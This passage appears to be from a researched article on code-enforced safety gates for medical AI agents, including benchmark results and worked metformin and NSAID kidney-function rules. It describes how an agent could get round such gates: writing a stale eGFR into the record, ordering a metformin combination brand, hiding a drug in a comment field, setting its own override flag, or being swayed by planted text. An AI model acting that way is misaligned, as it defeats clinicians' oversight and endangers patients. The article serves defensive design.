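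The record can also change between the check and the action, for example if a new blood result arrives while an order waits for a doctor's approval. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype that connects agents to simulated hospital devices and handles this problem. Each proposal includes an expiry time and a digital fingerprint of the data it is based on. The software repeats its checks when a person approves the proposal, and the approval fails if the data has changed or gone out of date.

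### Conditions for the guarantee

A gate can guarantee a limit only if every route to the record passes through it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this principle complete mediation. If the agent has a password that lets it write to the record directly, it can bypass the gate. A hospital can prevent this by giving the password only to the gate.

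Hong and colleagues distinguish agents with a fixed set of tools from general-purpose agents that can operate a screen or run commands. A developer can list every tool a booking or prescribing agent has and put a check on each one that changes anything. This is much harder for an agent that can write and run its own programs, because a program with a harmless name may perform the forbidden act. In tests on software agents, *ActPlane* (2026) detected 77.2% of violations with checks in the operating system, whereas three methods that inspected tool calls detected 34–40%.

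The agent must also be unable to change the gate. The gate should run under a separate account, and the agent should have no write access to its code, rules or settings. The agent could also change a verdict, less obviously, by changing the data. Suppose it copies an outside letter's eGFR of 52 into the record with today's date. The gate then reads 52 as the newest result and allows the metformin, even though its code is unchanged. The kidney rule should therefore accept results only from sources that the agent can't write to.

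Gerlach and Fischer took the strictest approach and gave the agent no power to act. For example, it can propose setting a ventilator to 45% oxygen, and the software checks that the value lies between 21% and 100%. If the proposal passes, the software records it as acceptable but doesn't change the ventilator's settings, even after a person approves the proposal. They state that this guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with the code or settings and that the agent can't reach the devices by another path.

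The action also has to be structured. The metformin rule works because the drug's name is in a field where code can find it. Many order systems also have a comment box, and an agent could order a "miscellaneous medication" and type "metformin 500 mg twice a day" in the comment. A gate can reject orders that lack a recognised drug code, or send them to a pharmacist, but it can't reliably interpret the comment. Eminovic and colleagues scored only the structured statements in their agents' documents, but they screened the optional free text separately and found no further serious errors. This is mildly reassuring for radiology documents.

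Advice can reach a patient without any order. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested in *PhysicianBench* used one set of tools to place orders, send messages and book appointments, and a separate tool to save notes. A gate that covered only medication orders would stop the metformin prescription, but the agent could still message the woman telling her to restart the tablets she has at home. It could write the same advice in a note, and a busy doctor might enter the order by hand. The agent's gate wouldn't catch that order, though ordinary order-entry alerts might.

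Spoken advice is even harder to check, because software can't retract an instruction to take a drug once the patient has heard it. A developer can filter the text before the agent speaks it, with the weaknesses described above, or restrict what the agent may talk about, as *Aletheia* did with dosing questions.

### An experiment with airline bookings

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues measured the benefit of gates on the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent to cancel or change bookings. The agent has the airline's written policy, but the booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. The main test used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so anyone reading the transcript would have seen no sign of a problem. A record system that accepts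 every correctly formatted medication order would allow the same kind of silent failure.

With four gates in place, the agent completed 42.0% of 250 runs correctly, up from 29.6% without them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points, but a repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same result (30.8% to 43.1%). Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change in the other 24 tasks could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it got right on all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

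Reddy and colleagues then compared each rejected call with the correct solution to the task. A gate's precision is the share of its rejections that were right.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only bookings that qualify | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
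| Keep baggage changes within the policy | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage and cancellation gates were both deterministic, but the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections. There is only weak evidence for Reddy and colleagues' claim that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the improvement. Removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points, and differences of that size may well be noise.

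The cancellation gate was most useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate checked the booking's details in the database, so the false information didn't affect its decision. In another task, the gate repeatedly rejected forbidden calls, but the agent never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts.

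A smaller test used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates rejected calls in 43 of 250 runs. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but the confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the test. Success fell on three of the tasks where the gates rejected calls.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them. They also didn't try a more forceful prompt, which might have achieved part of the gain without gates. Each rejection came with a reason, which may have helped the agent as much as the block did.

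Gates did not improve success in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the shop's own software already rejects most forbidden requests. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, though a bug in one gate also blocked corrected requests that the shop would have accepted. A hospital should therefore check which orders its record system already rejects, and whether it still rejects them when an agent places them through the programming interface.

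Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks, including a medical one. Of those requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the fields of a tool call. Agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them.

### When the check itself fails

The pseudocode above doesn't cover what happens if the laboratory system doesn't respond or a rule crashes. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open. If a gate crashed, the software logged the error and let the call through, so that a bug in a gate couldn't create new false blocks. That is reasonable for a research test with simulated passengers.

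For a real patient, the choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that an unchecked order is one the rule would have rejected, *H* the harm if such an order goes through, and *D* the harm of delaying a sound one. Stopping the order is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

If 1% of orders are forbidden, a gate should fail closed, blocking any order it can't check, whenever a forbidden order does more than 99 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. Metformin orders easily meet that test, because waiting a few hours for the laboratory system does a patient with type 2 diabetes almost no harm. Orders for adrenaline to treat a severe allergic reaction don't, because a few minutes' delay can be fatal. A hospital should therefore make this choice separately for each rule. If the whole system fails closed, a laboratory outage could stop every order on a ward, including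 those that don't depend on kidney function.

The formula treats failures as random, but they often aren't. A rule that crashes whenever a patient's age is recorded in months will crash for every infant. If it fails open, infants lose the rule's protection while the system appears to work normally. If it fails closed, orders for infants stop, so somebody soon reports the fault. This is another reason to fail closed when no clinician will see the order before it takes effect.

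Failing closed also doesn't have to leave the patient untreated. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out but doesn't let outsiders in. A hospital can similarly block the agent's order and still let a clinician place it by hand. That works only if the handoff reaches someone in time, so an agent that works overnight without staff on call is poorly suited to urgent orders.

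Eminovic and colleagues designed their software to fail closed, so it blocked the action if the judge model broke down. It also rejected any claim about the status of a report or task that no rule covered, which caused 63 of the 125 false blocks when the fixed rules ran alone. Rejecting unknown cases may suit a short list of permitted tools, but a gate that rejected every drug without its own rule would stop most prescribing. A missing blood result is a different problem, because the check runs properly but has nothing to compare.

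### What a gate can't enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a program can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs. Computer scientists call these policies safety properties, and they have the form "this never happens". A series of actions breaks such a policy at a definite step, and no later action can undo the violation. A monitor enforces the policy by refusing that step.

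Ray proves a version of this for agents whose actions can't be undone. A gate can enforce a policy without blocking any permitted series of actions only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can detect the forbidden step from the information it has. That often requires memory. Suppose a rule limits a patient to 4 g of paracetamol a day. A gate that checked each order alone would allow two orders, each for 1 g four times a day, which total 8 g. To enforce the limit, the gate needs a running total for each patient and day, covering every product that contains the drug.

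Some conditions aren't recorded as a number. For a rule about patients with unstable circulation, *ClinGuard* uses measurable substitutes, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. Code can apply these substitutes exactly, but a patient with a pressure of 66 may also be unstable. A judge model can decide instead, but it will make some errors, and a stricter judge that misses fewer violations also blocks more sound actions. In one of Ray's tests, a judge that missed about 1% of violations blocked 78% of harmless requests.

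A gate can't make a required action happen. Ray's example is the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it also stops customers who would have confirmed. The clinical equivalent is a policy that every patient who starts vancomycin eventually has the level in their blood measured. The test could always be done later, so there is never a step for the gate to refuse. A 48-hour deadline would define when the agent has broken the policy, but the gate still couldn't prevent this, because it can only refuse actions and the deadline can pass without one.

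Designers can turn some duties into prohibitions. A gate could reject any vancomycin order that arrives without an order for the blood test, or reject later doses until the result is back. But requiring the test order doesn't ensure that anyone draws the blood, and withholding doses could leave a serious infection untreated.

The same method works when an agent reports that it has finished. In the radiology study, 55% of the serious errors arose at this point, for example when an agent closed a case without requesting a clarification it needed. A rule can block the closing report until the agent has made the request, but it has no effect on an agent that stops without reporting.

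A gate also has nothing to check when an agent never requests an action. In one *PhysicianBench* case, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 named a referral but didn't order it. To catch such omissions, a hospital needs a program that runs without waiting for a tool call. It could check every hour for patients whose plan mentions a referral that hasn't been ordered, or who are on vancomycin without a recent drug level, and alert a clinician.

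## Writing a kidney-function rule as code

So far the metformin rule has been a single comparison with 30, but the US label requires more. One supplier's current version, A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026), gives six instructions about kidney function, which apply at different times.

| Label instruction | Event that should trigger a check | Natural form in code |
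|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated at an eGFR below 30 | Any metformin order | Hard rule |
| Starting not recommended at 30 to 45 | An order that starts metformin | Soft rule |
| Weigh benefit and risk if a current user's eGFR falls below 45 | An order that continues metformin | Soft rule |
| Stop if a current user's eGFR falls below 30 | A new blood result | Alert to a clinician |
| Measure eGFR before starting and at least once a year | A first order, then the calendar | Hard rule for the first order, then a reminder |
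| Pause metformin around some scans that use iodine contrast dye | An order for the scan | Separate rule on scan orders |

A gate on metformin orders can apply the first three instructions and part of the fifth. The others need a program that reacts to blood results, dates or scan orders.

### From label to branches

The label doesn't use the terms "hard" and "soft". "Contraindicated" fits a hard rule well, and "not recommended" leaves room for a doctor's judgement, so a soft rule is a reasonable reading. In simplified form:

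```
function metformin_rule(order, patient):
    if metformin is not an ingredient of order.drug:
        return allow

    if patient has metabolic acidosis or a metformin allergy:
        return reject("contraindicated")
    if patient is on dialysis:
        return reject("severe kidney impairment")
    if patient.age < 18:
        return handoff("needs a children's kidney formula")

    egfr = latest eGFR by CKD-EPI 2021, in mL/min/1.73 m²
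    if egfr is missing:
        return reject("measure eGFR first")

    if egfr < 30:
        return reject("contraindicated below 30")
    if egfr < 45 and patient does not already take metformin:
        return warn("starting not recommended from 30 to 45")
    if egfr < 45:
        return warn("weigh benefit and risk of continuing")

    return allow
```

The warnings go to the clinician who approves the agent's orders. If nobody approves them, the code should return a handoff instead.

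The order of the lines matters. If a developer moved the two tests for 45 above the test for 30, the 71-year-old woman with an eGFR of 27 would get a warning instead of a rejection. The dialysis line has to come before any comparison because dialysis removes creatinine from the blood and so raises the calculated eGFR. A 60-year-old man with kidney failure might have a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL just after a session. That converts to an eGFR of about 37, which would pass the hard limit.

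The first line checks ingredients because a drug's name may not reveal them. When the FDA changed the limits in 2016, it listed 21 brands that contain metformin, 16 of which also contain another diabetes drug. One of these, Jentadueto, contains metformin and linagliptin. If a rule searched only for the word "metformin", an agent whose metformin order was rejected could order Jentadueto instead, and the order would pass.

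The developer also has to settle points that the label leaves open. The label advises against starting "between 30 to 45", which doesn't make clear whether 45 is included. The pseudocode treats 45 as acceptable, though either choice is defensible. Laboratories often report whole numbers, so 29.6 may reach the gate as 30 and produce a warning instead of a rejection. The developer should document and test how the code handles both cases.

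The code's definition of "already takes metformin" has to account for temporary stops. For patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60, the label calls for stopping metformin at or before a contrast scan, checking eGFR 48 hours later and restarting if kidney function is stable. If the medication list shows the drug as stopped, the code will treat the restart as a new start. It would then warn against starting metformin in a patient with a stable eGFR of 40, although the label supports restarting it. The gate could search past orders as well as the current list, but someone must decide how far back to look.

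The third instruction has a similar problem. It applies when a patient's eGFR falls below 45, but the code checks only whether the value is below 45 today. Without a record that a doctor has already weighed the benefit and risk, the code will repeat the warning at every renewal.

Some limits that prescribers associate with metformin come from sources other than the US label. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility in Patients* (Traiwanatham, Jantarapootirat and colleagues, 2026) mentions a maximum of 1,000 mg a day when eGFR falls below 45, which is not in the label's kidney instructions. A hospital that wants this limit too should record its separate source, so that nobody deletes or keeps it by mistake when the label changes.

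### One patient, two formulas

The pseudocode names its formula because the choice can reverse the verdict. CKD-EPI 2021, from a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, is the usual formula for eGFR in US adults. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* gives it as

eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

where *S* is blood creatinine in mg/dL, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The result is in mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface. The "min" and "max" terms let creatinine count differently above and below κ. When *S* is above κ, the "min" term equals 1 and drops out.

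The older Cockcroft–Gault formula dates from 1976 and estimates creatinine clearance in plain mL/min. Tufts Medicine gives it as

CrCl = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × S) × 0.85 (if female)

Suppose a woman is 82 years old, weighs 50 kg, is 155 cm tall and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. Her creatinine is exactly twice κ, so

eGFR = 142 × 2^(−1.2) × 0.9938^82 × 1.012 ≈ 37.6

CrCl = (58 × 50) / (72 × 1.4) × 0.85 ≈ 24.5

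A rule that rejects "kidney function below 30" would therefore accept her order under one formula and reject it under the other. For a woman of her age and weight, this happens at any creatinine between about 1.14 and 1.69.

Part of the gap comes from her size. Her eGFR describes how well her kidneys would filter if she had a body surface of 1.73 m², but she is smaller than that. The Mosteller formula estimates her body surface as the square root of height times weight divided by 3,600, which is √(155 × 50 / 3,600), or 1.47 m². Her own filtration rate is then

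37.6 × 1.47 / 1.73 ≈ 32 mL/min

Body size accounts for nearly 6 points of the 13-point difference between the formulas. Much of the rest comes from how they adjust for age. From age 62 to 82, with nothing else changed, the Cockcroft–Gault estimate falls by 26% and the CKD-EPI 2021 estimate falls by 12%.

For metformin, the label largely determines which number to use. Its limits refer to eGFR in mL/min/1.73 m², so her value is 37.6. If she isn't taking metformin yet, the rule should warn that starting it isn't recommended, and if she already takes it, the rule should prompt a reassessment. It shouldn't reject the order outright.

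Her corrected value of 32 narrowly leads to the same result. With a creatinine of 1.5, her eGFR would be 34.6 and her corrected rate 29.3, so a developer who corrected for body size, meaning to improve the rule, would turn a warning into a rejection. Naming a variable `kidney_function` makes this mistake more likely. It is safer to store each limit with its measure, unit and source, and to have the code block comparisons between a limit and a different kind of value.

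The gate can also calculate eGFR itself from creatinine, age and sex, so that it does not rely on the laboratory's choice of formula. Both formulas assume that creatinine is stable, so neither is reliable during acute kidney injury.

### How often the formula changes the verdict

Traiwanatham and colleagues measured this using 2014 to 2024 records from 46,788 patients with diabetes at two Thai university hospitals. They included only patients whose creatinine was fairly stable. The average age was 66, and about two thirds took metformin. The researchers applied five formulas to each patient's latest creatinine and grouped the results using cutoffs of 30 and 45. They converted the Cockcroft–Gault values to mL/min/1.73 m², the unit used by the other four formulas.

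Their reference formula was CKD-EPI 2009, the predecessor of the 2021 formula. In the table, "stricter" means a formula put the patient below the limit when the reference didn't, and "more lenient" means the reverse.

| Formula | Agrees at 30 | Stricter at 30 | More lenient at 30 | Agrees at 45 | Stricter at 45 | More lenient at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 99.45% | 0% | 0.55% | 97.73% | 0% | 2.27% |
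| MDRD (an older eGFR formula) | 99.70% | 0.07% | 0.23% | 99.05% | 0.45% | 0.50% |
| Thai GFR | 98.56% | 0% | 1.44% | 96.09% | 0% | 3.91% |
| Cockcroft–Gault | 96.69% | 3.01% | 0.31% | 89.60% | 9.42% | 0.98% |

Agreement looks high mainly because most of the patients were far from any limit. Only 1,990 of them, about 4%, had an eGFR below 30 by the reference formula. Cockcroft–Gault put 3,254 below 30, but about 1,400 of those were at 30 or above by the reference formula. So if a hospital used Cockcroft–Gault in a hard metformin rule, about 43% of the patients it blocked would have been allowed the drug under the reference formula. With a cutoff of 45, the share would be nearly half.

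Errors in the other direction also affect a larger share of the patients below the cutoff than of the whole study. For 1.44% of everyone in the study, the Thai formula gave a value of 30 or higher when the reference gave one below 30. Those people were a third of the patients whom the reference put below 30.

Among the 30,805 patients taking metformin, 340 had an eGFR below 30 by CKD-EPI 2021 and 1,140 by Cockcroft–Gault. Switching a gate from the first formula to the second could therefore more than triple the number of current users it blocks from taking the drug, without any change in their health.

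Cockcroft–Gault's steeper decline with age probably explains more of its lower values than the reasons Traiwanatham and colleagues suggest. They attribute the lower values to the formula's dependence on weight and its lack of adjustment for body surface area, but they had already made that adjustment. With the same adjustment, the 82-year-old's creatinine clearance is 28.8, which is still below 30.

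The study can't show which formula was right because nobody measured the patients' true filtration rates. A "stricter" result is a false block only if the reference was correct. The study also didn't track outcomes for patients who kept or lost metformin.

The paper prints the Cockcroft–Gault factor for women as 0.085 instead of 0.85. The researchers must have used the correct value in their calculations, since more than half the patients were women and the median clearance was 69. A developer or language model that copied the printed factor into code would calculate a clearance of 2.4 for the 82-year-old. Testing the code on one example of a woman whose correct clearance is known would catch the error.

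### The change to a race-free formula

The 2009 formula multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A task force of two US kidney organisations reviewed this practice and, according to ADLM's *Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, called on all US laboratories to switch immediately to the 2021 formula, which doesn't use race.

The switch lowered eGFR estimates for Black patients and raised them for non-Black patients. If the 82-year-old is Black, her eGFR fell from 40.5 to 37.6, and if she isn't, it rose from 34.9 to 37.6. Neither change crosses a metformin limit. With a creatinine of 1.7, though, a Black woman of the same age would have dropped from 32.0 to 29.8, and a hard rule that had allowed her metformin would now reject it.

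Few patients are that close to a limit. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues, 2025) compared the formulas in 300 Black patients at a diabetes clinic in Washington, DC. Removing the race coefficient lowered the average eGFR from 81.8 to 75.0, but the share of patients ineligible for metformin rose only from 8.02% to 8.36%, a difference of one patient. Among 10,000 simulated patients based on the same clinic, 196 more became ineligible. Most of the real patients had fairly healthy kidneys, and the researchers expect a larger effect in groups with worse kidney function.

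In the Thai study, the new formula raised eGFR by about 4.5 points on average. It moved 257 patients from below 30 to 30 or above and moved none in the other direction. A metformin rule became more permissive for these patients, although no one had edited it.

Both versions are biased. According to NIDDK, the 2021 creatinine formula overestimates filtration by about 4% on average in non-Black people and underestimates it by about 4% in Black people. A formula that adds cystatin C, another substance the kidneys clear from the blood, is more accurate. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues cite evidence that it cuts the average underestimate in Black patients from 3.6 points to 0.1. NIDDK considers the combined formula particularly important near a critical limit. A gate could follow this advice by requesting a cystatin C test when eGFR falls between, say, 27 and 33, instead of treating 29.8 and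 30.2 as different conditions. Many clinics don't routinely offer the test, so the rule would still need to cover patients without a cystatin C result.

### Why labels and laboratories use different measures

Laboratories report eGFR per 1.73 m² so that doctors can compare people of different sizes when detecting and staging kidney disease. Drug doses should instead depend on the uncorrected rate in mL/min, because a small person's kidneys clear less drug per minute even when they are healthy for that person's size.

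Drug labels also reflect the methods available for assessing kidney function when the manufacturer studied the drug. NIDDK's *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease* lists labels based on blood creatinine alone, measured clearance, Cockcroft–Gault and several eGFR formulas. It cites a 2009 simulation in which the choice of formula made little difference to the recommended dose for most patients and most drugs. This finding is less reassuring for small, elderly or very heavy patients.

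One patient may need several measures of kidney function at once. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* (Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026) describes a 63-year-old woman who is 157 cm tall and weighs 93 kg. Her eGFR is 56 mL/min/1.73 m², or about 65 mL/min for her actual body size. Cockcroft–Gault gives 77 mL/min with her actual weight and 55 mL/min with an adjusted weight that discounts some of the excess. The table shows what the European labels for her four drugs require.

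| Drug and question | What the label uses | Her value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empagliflozin (diabetes): raise to 25 mg? | eGFR per 1.73 m², at least 60 | 56 | No |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure): is 40 mg a day too much? | Cockcroft–Gault; 20 mg maximum from 20 to 60 | 55 or 77 | Depends on the weight used |
| Apixaban (blood thinner): is the reduced dose right? | Cockcroft–Gault with actual weight | 77 | No, she needs the full dose |
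| Pregabalin (nerve pain): is 450 mg a day too much? | Cockcroft–Gault; 300 mg maximum from 30 to 60 | 55 or 77 | Depends on the weight used |

A program that stored only her eGFR of 56 would get the empagliflozin decision right but would have no valid input for the other three. For olmesartan and pregabalin, the correct formula gives two answers, depending on which body weight is used. Dworakowska and colleagues lean towards the lower dose of olmesartan, because using actual weight tends to overestimate kidney function in obesity. For pregabalin, they would base the dose on pain control and side effects. A hard rule suits neither case, but a gate could calculate both values and refer the decision to a clinician when they fall on opposite sides of a limit.

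Regulators are trying to reduce the confusion. The FDA's *Pharmacokinetics in Patients with Impaired Renal Function* (2024) recommends that drug companies use eGFR rather than Cockcroft–Gault in new studies and express dosing advice in mL/min. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also asks for dosing advice in mL/min. But this guidance doesn't change existing labels, and metformin's current label still uses mL/min/1.73 m².

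In June 2026, five US pharmacy organisations went further and backed replacing Cockcroft–Gault with CKD-EPI 2021, corrected for body size, for drug decisions in adults, in a statement published by the National Kidney Foundation (2026). The 82-year-old's estimate would rise from 24.5 to 32, so a rule that blocks orders below 30 would no longer stop hers.

Accuracy is a strong reason to switch from Cockcroft–Gault to the corrected eGFR. Cockcroft and Gault used data from 249 white men and estimated the 15% reduction for women without measuring it. In recent studies, the corrected eGFR was better than Cockcroft–Gault at predicting how fast patients cleared vancomycin and several other antibiotics.

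A more accurate estimate of kidney function may not suit a limit that researchers set using a less accurate one. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* (Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection for newer blood thinners such as apixaban, whose trials used Cockcroft–Gault to choose doses. Changing the formula changes the dose for 4% to 34% of patients, depending on the drug, and nobody has tested prospectively whether those patients do better or worse. Too much of these drugs can cause a major bleed, and too little can allow a stroke.

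Keeping the old formula doesn't fully preserve the old limits either. The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* says that laboratories had standardised most creatinine tests by 2011, which lowered the average result by 12%. On an older test, the 82-year-old's creatinine of 1.4 might have been about 1.6, and her clearance would have been about 21 instead of 24.5.

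For blood thinners, it is probably safer to keep the formula in the label, because the trials measured strokes and bleeds at doses set with that formula. For many older drugs, the kidney-function limits rest on weaker evidence, so the case for switching formulas is stronger. A hospital should therefore decide drug by drug, since replacing the formula through one shared setting would change dozens of rules at once.

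Some rules must include the reason the patient is taking the drug. Apixaban's dose for preventing stroke in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is halved if at least two of these are true: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a creatinine of at least 1.5. The 82-year-old meets the first two conditions, so she gets the reduced dose whichever kidney formula the gate uses. If she were taking apixaban for a clot in the lung, these conditions would not apply and she would get the full dose. Sorce and colleagues call this "counter-intuitive, but correct". A rule based only on her age, weight and blood results would give the wrong dose in one of these two cases.

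### A rule for a painkiller

Suppose the agent now proposes meloxicam, an NSAID, for the 82-year-old's painful knee. The metformin rule doesn't cover this order, so the gate needs another rule.

The boxed warning, the most prominent part of the label, covers heart attacks, strokes and bleeding in the gut, but not kidney damage, in RemedyRepack's *Meloxicam tablets, for oral use* (July 2026). The kidney advice is in the dosing section. The *FDA Label for Meloxicam* advises against the drug in "severe renal impairment" and sets a maximum of 7.5 mg a day for patients on haemodialysis, which filters blood through a machine.

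To check a blood result, code needs a number in place of the word "severe". The FDA's guidance for drug studies defines "severe" as values below 30 mL/min, but only for designing studies. Some meloxicam labels set the limit at a creatinine clearance of 20, while some naproxen labels set it at 30. The 82-year-old, whose clearance is 24.5, could therefore have meloxicam but not naproxen, though meloxicam is probably not that much gentler on her kidneys. A hospital might reasonably choose one limit for all NSAIDs, but it should record that limit as its own policy and not as the label's.

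The wording on naproxen is also less absolute than metformin's. DrugCard's copy of the naproxen label advises avoiding the drug in advanced kidney disease but allows exceptions. It also calls for monitoring in patients with heart failure or dehydration, whatever their eGFR. A rule that reflects all this might be:

```
function nsaid_rule(order, patient):
    if order.drug is not an NSAID:
        return allow

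    if patient is on haemodialysis:
        if order.drug is meloxicam and order.daily_dose > 7.5 mg:
            return reject("maximum on haemodialysis is 7.5 mg a day")
        return handoff("NSAID for a dialysis patient")

    if patient takes a diuretic and a RAS inhibitor:
        return handoff("risk of sudden kidney failure")

    value = patient's result for the measure in the NSAID policy
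    if value is missing:
        return handoff("no kidney result")
    if value < limit in the NSAID policy:
        return handoff("avoid unless there is no safer option")

    return allow
```

Most branches return a handoff instead of the rejection that the metformin rule returned. The agent still can't place the order, but a clinician can decide that the patient is an exception. How often clinicians should be able to override such rules is a separate problem.

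### Where a single cut-off fails

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, the review that proposed hard limits for agents, used a simpler rule that prohibits nephrotoxic drugs when eGFR is below 30. Three invented patients show what this rule would miss.

| Patient | Single cut-off at 30 | What the patient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 74, eGFR 34, takes a diuretic and a RAS inhibitor, has been vomiting for two days | Allows the NSAID | No NSAID |
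| Woman of 58 on haemodialysis who no longer passes urine, wants meloxicam 7.5 mg a day | Blocks it | A clinician's decision |
| Man of 80 with terminal cancer and bone pain, eGFR 26, can't tolerate opioids | Blocks it | A clinician's decision |

The first man is at the highest risk of kidney injury, yet his is the only order the cut-off allows. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't help him, and raising it to 35 would block orders for many patients at much lower risk. The longer rule catches his order through his medication list. It doesn't detect his vomiting, which may appear only in a note, so his order would still go through if he took no diuretic.

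The woman on dialysis has almost no kidney function left for an NSAID to damage, so the main reason for the rule no longer applies to her, though the risks of bleeding and heart attack remain. Another dialysis patient might still pass some urine and have good reason to protect their remaining kidney function. Being on dialysis is therefore not enough to justify automatic approval. The dose limit is easier to code. RemedyRepack's label is for a 15 mg tablet, and one a day would be double the haemodialysis maximum, so the agent would have to order a different strength.

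Dialysis also shows why an exception for one drug can't be assumed to apply to another. Metformin is contraindicated in severe kidney impairment, with no exception for patients on dialysis. Haemodialysis removes metformin, and the label recommends it as a treatment for lactic acidosis caused by the drug, but this doesn't make metformin safe for dialysis patients, because the drug would build up between sessions.

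For the man with cancer, relieving his pain now matters more than protecting his kidneys for years to come. Whether he has a safer option depends on what he has tried, how he reacted and what he wants. A developer could add a field called `no_safer_alternative` to the order and let the order through when the field is true. Only a clinician should be able to set the field, because if the agent could set it, the model could bypass the rule whenever it rates the drug as worthwhile. The clinician should have to give a reason and an expiry date, so that an exception made for a week of severe pain doesn't still apply a year later.

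## Giving the rule patient data it can trust

Almost every fact that a rule uses, including `no_safer_alternative`, has to come from a source the agent can't control. If the model supplies the eGFR that the code compares with 30, the model in effect decides the verdict. The gate should therefore read each fact from the record, never from the model's summary of it.

### How the model ends up supplying the facts

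Developers can lose this separation without noticing. The newest creatinine may be in a scanned letter, so a model extracts it and code does the arithmetic. The agent may fill in the eGFR field on the order form, or the rule may search for "metformin" in a drug name that the agent typed. In each case the code runs every time and gives the right answer for the inputs it got from the model, so the log looks fine. For the 71-year-old woman, the log entry would be "eGFR 52, limit 30, allowed".

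Models pick the wrong value, unit or date from a note often enough that *From Scores to Steps* (2025) gives this error its own category in a list of medical calculation errors. Extraction by a model also gets worse as the workload grows, which doesn't happen with a database lookup. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (2026), Klang, Omar and colleagues gave agents batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. A single agent got 73.1% right with five tasks and 16.6% with 80. When a coordinator gave each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%.

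More careful extraction helps, but it has limits. In *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), a language model extracted values from notes, and code used them to calculate six clinical scores, including Cockcroft–Gault. The model had to support every value with a quotation, and the code discarded any value whose quotation wasn't in the note word for word. On invented notes, with a simulated doctor answering questions, the system put 99.4% of patients in the right category. On real case reports, the code's range of possible answers excluded the true one in 5–7% of cases because of extraction errors. The quotation check stops a model from inventing a value, but not from choosing an old one, such as the "eGFR 52" in the woman's note.

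Sometimes a note is the only source for a patient's data. *ClinGuard* lets a model interpret such text but never approves an action based on a low-confidence reading, and it suggests 0.9 as a starting confidence cut-off. A simpler policy is to let extracted text make the gate stricter but never more lenient. The gate could then send an order to a clinician based on a letter reporting an eGFR of 24, but it couldn't release an order based on a letter reporting 52.

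The agent in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* has to fill in standard FHIR fields, including a test code, to get a laboratory result. The gate can use the same kind of request, but developers should fix the test code in advance so that the gate doesn't retrieve urine creatinine when the rule requires blood creatinine.

Structured entries can be wrong too, especially if a model wrote them. *One note in three* (2026) examined three products that turn recorded consultations into notes. One replaced ibuprofen in a patient's medication list with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. A rule against combining an NSAID with a diuretic and a RAS inhibitor would then not trigger, because the list would contain no NSAID. The same product described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". If a note recorded the 82-year-old woman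 as a man, her eGFR would rise from 37.6 to about 50 and the metformin warning would disappear. None of the products had access to a patient record, and one that did wouldn't need to guess. The gate should still take sex from the hospital's registration data and creatinine from the laboratory.

Misleading text in a record can sway a language model, whether an attacker planted it or a colleague made a mistake. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose treating all retrieved text as untrusted input. A gate that reads only structured results would ignore a note claiming that the woman's kidneys have recovered. The gate wouldn't help if the note led the model to place a harmful order that no rule covers or to leave out a treatment she needs, or if someone had entered the false value in the laboratory field.

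Each input needs its own check, and the right response to a failure varies.

| Input | Check | Verdict if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The order is for the patient whose chart the clinician opened | Reject |
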